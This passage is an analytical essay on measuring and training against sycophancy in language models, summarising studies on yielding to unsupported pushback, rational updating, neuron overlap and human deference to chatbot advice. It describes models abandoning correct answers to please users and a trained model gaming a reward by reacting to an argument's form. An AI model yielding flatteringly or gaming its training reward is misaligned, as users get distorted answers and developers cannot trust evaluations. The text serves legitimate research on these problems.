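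Replacing a rebuttal with a side-by-side comparison changes the speaker and also removes the conversation in which the model gave its first answer. Suttle and Lillis found that such a conversation made some of the judges they tested more willing to change their decisions and others less willing. BASIL isolated the effect of the speaker better by changing only whether an opinion was attributed to the user or a third party. Wang and Koch similarly attributed a planted rating to either the user or another AI.

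It can be reasonable for a model to respond differently depending on who is speaking. Ma and colleagues gave models the same factual note either as a reference or as the user's own claim, beginning with "I think". All four models corrected fewer of their errors when the note came from the user, with Qwen3-8B's average correction rate falling from 53.7% to 40.0%. This is the opposite of sycophancy, and it makes sense to trust a reference work more than someone's recollection. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when the narrators of everyday conflicts added a justification of their own behavior, it often backfired. A model may be right to discount a defense by someone who wants to be excused, but it should still consider any good reason the defense contains.

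The speakers in the reversal test should therefore differ in a way unrelated to how much they know. One copy of the conversation could present the rebuttal as the user's own opinion, and another could present it as a message the user passes on from a stranger without comment. If the rating returns to 4 in the first copy but only to 3 in the second, half of the return depended on whose opinion it was.

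### Training a model to pass

A developer who wanted a model to do well on these controls might train it to ignore pushback that contains no reasons, but this can also make it ignore pushback that contains good ones. Ma and colleagues distinguish unsupported yielding, where a model gives up a right answer after a user disagrees without offering new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones, averaged over four datasets, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

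They then trained four small models with a method that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. In one version, the preferred reply always held firm against an unsupported objection. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 the model also became worse at updating, either on reference notes or on the same notes in the user's voice. The other four all involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before the training and yielded more after it.

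In several cases, training only for updating made models yield more often to unsupported objections. On a set of math problems, it raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B corrected its errors after seeing a reference note by 15.0 points, but also raised its rate of yielding to unsupported objections by 11.7 points. Training for both updating and firmness worked better. On the fact-checking dataset where firmness training had cut Llama-3.1-8B's updating by about 50 points, joint training reduced yielding by 26.4 points and raised updating slightly. However, by Ma and colleagues' count, joint training failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of the 16 combinations.

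To find an explanation, the researchers ranked each model's neurons by how much they contributed to the change of answer, once for yielding and once for updating. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating. The average changes in the models' internal activity also pointed in similar directions for the two behaviors. This suggests that a model has a common mechanism for changing its answer, so it is hard to make the model yield less to bad reasons without also making it update less on good ones.

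The overlap may be somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues compared each kind of feedback with no feedback, so neurons that respond to any second message would appear in both lists. Comparing each kind with a neutral follow-up instead, such as a remark about the weather, would exclude those neurons. The two behaviors can still be partly separated. Ma and colleagues also adjusted the models' activity directly, using one direction for each behavior. When they removed the part that the two directions shared, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

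These results make the reversal fraction a bad training target. If the reward depends on moving back after the strongest counterargument, an echo gets the full reward. If the developer also penalizes any movement after a bare endorsement, the model may learn to resist everything. It is better to reward the difference between how far the model moves after the counterargument and how far it moves after the bare endorsement. In the running dilemma, a model that moves back 2 points for the contract and 0.5 for the bare verdict would get 1.5, while an echo and an immovable model would both get 0.

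Real arguments are longer than bare verdicts and contain words like "because", so a model could still learn to get that reward by responding to those features without weighing the argument. The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded for its arguments, for example, came to hedge less in its advice (in 6.2% of replies, down from 25.5%) without judging any better. To detect this, a developer would have to keep some of the controls out of training. A model trained on strong arguments and bare verdicts should also keep its answer when it reads the parking-space reply, which has the length and form of a real argument. If it changes its answer, it has learned to respond to the form of an argument.

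Ma and colleagues used questions with known answers, but for moral dilemmas the developer has to decide which arguments deserve a response. The model will then learn the judges' blind spots along with their standards.

### How people respond to the same controls

People might not pass these controls either. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people in the UK everyday choices between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, an uncle has agreed to pay $200 for an old laptop, but an online platform then offers $300. Participants rated what they would do on a 100-point scale, used a chatbot for a while, and rated the choice again after it recommended the selfish option.

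Some participants read good reasons for the recommendation. Others read the recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved judgments 6.94 points toward the selfish option. Adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. The two groups together moved 8.4 points on average, which implies about 10 for the group with good reasons, so a modest benefit is possible. Absurd reasons moved judgments 6.93 points in the other direction, although they justify ignoring a recommendation more than doing the opposite. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire, so the result needs replicating.

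Participants did notice the quality of the reasons. They trusted the chatbot most when it gave good ones, less when it gave none, and least when it gave absurd ones. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they were better at recognizing the difference between good reasons and no reasons than at reacting to it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation because the chatbot made it, unless something in it makes them suspicious. Such people neither weigh the reasons nor agree with everything the chatbot says. A model with the same habit would reject the parking-space reply but accept the bare endorsement, "The warning is acceptable", as readily as the reply about the contract. An absurd or irrelevant argument therefore can't replace the endorsement-only control.

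Who gave the advice made little difference to how much it persuaded people. In an earlier experiment, Landes and colleagues attributed the same advice to either a human philosopher or an AI. Participants considered the human more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. In another experiment, half of the participants first saw the chatbot give inappropriate and rambling advice. They trusted it much less afterward, but its recommendation on the test dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the other participants. Many of the models in *Challenging the Evaluator* were more sensitive to the speaker, although the comparison is loose because they were answering questions with known answers.

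Good reasons may have added so little because people had already weighed them. Everyone knows that $300 is more than $200, and a reasonable person shouldn't move again on being told so. A fairer test would use a reason that most people miss, such as the uncle saying he would be just as happy with a newer laptop from a friend. If that moved people no further than the bare recommendation, it would be much stronger evidence that they were deferring.
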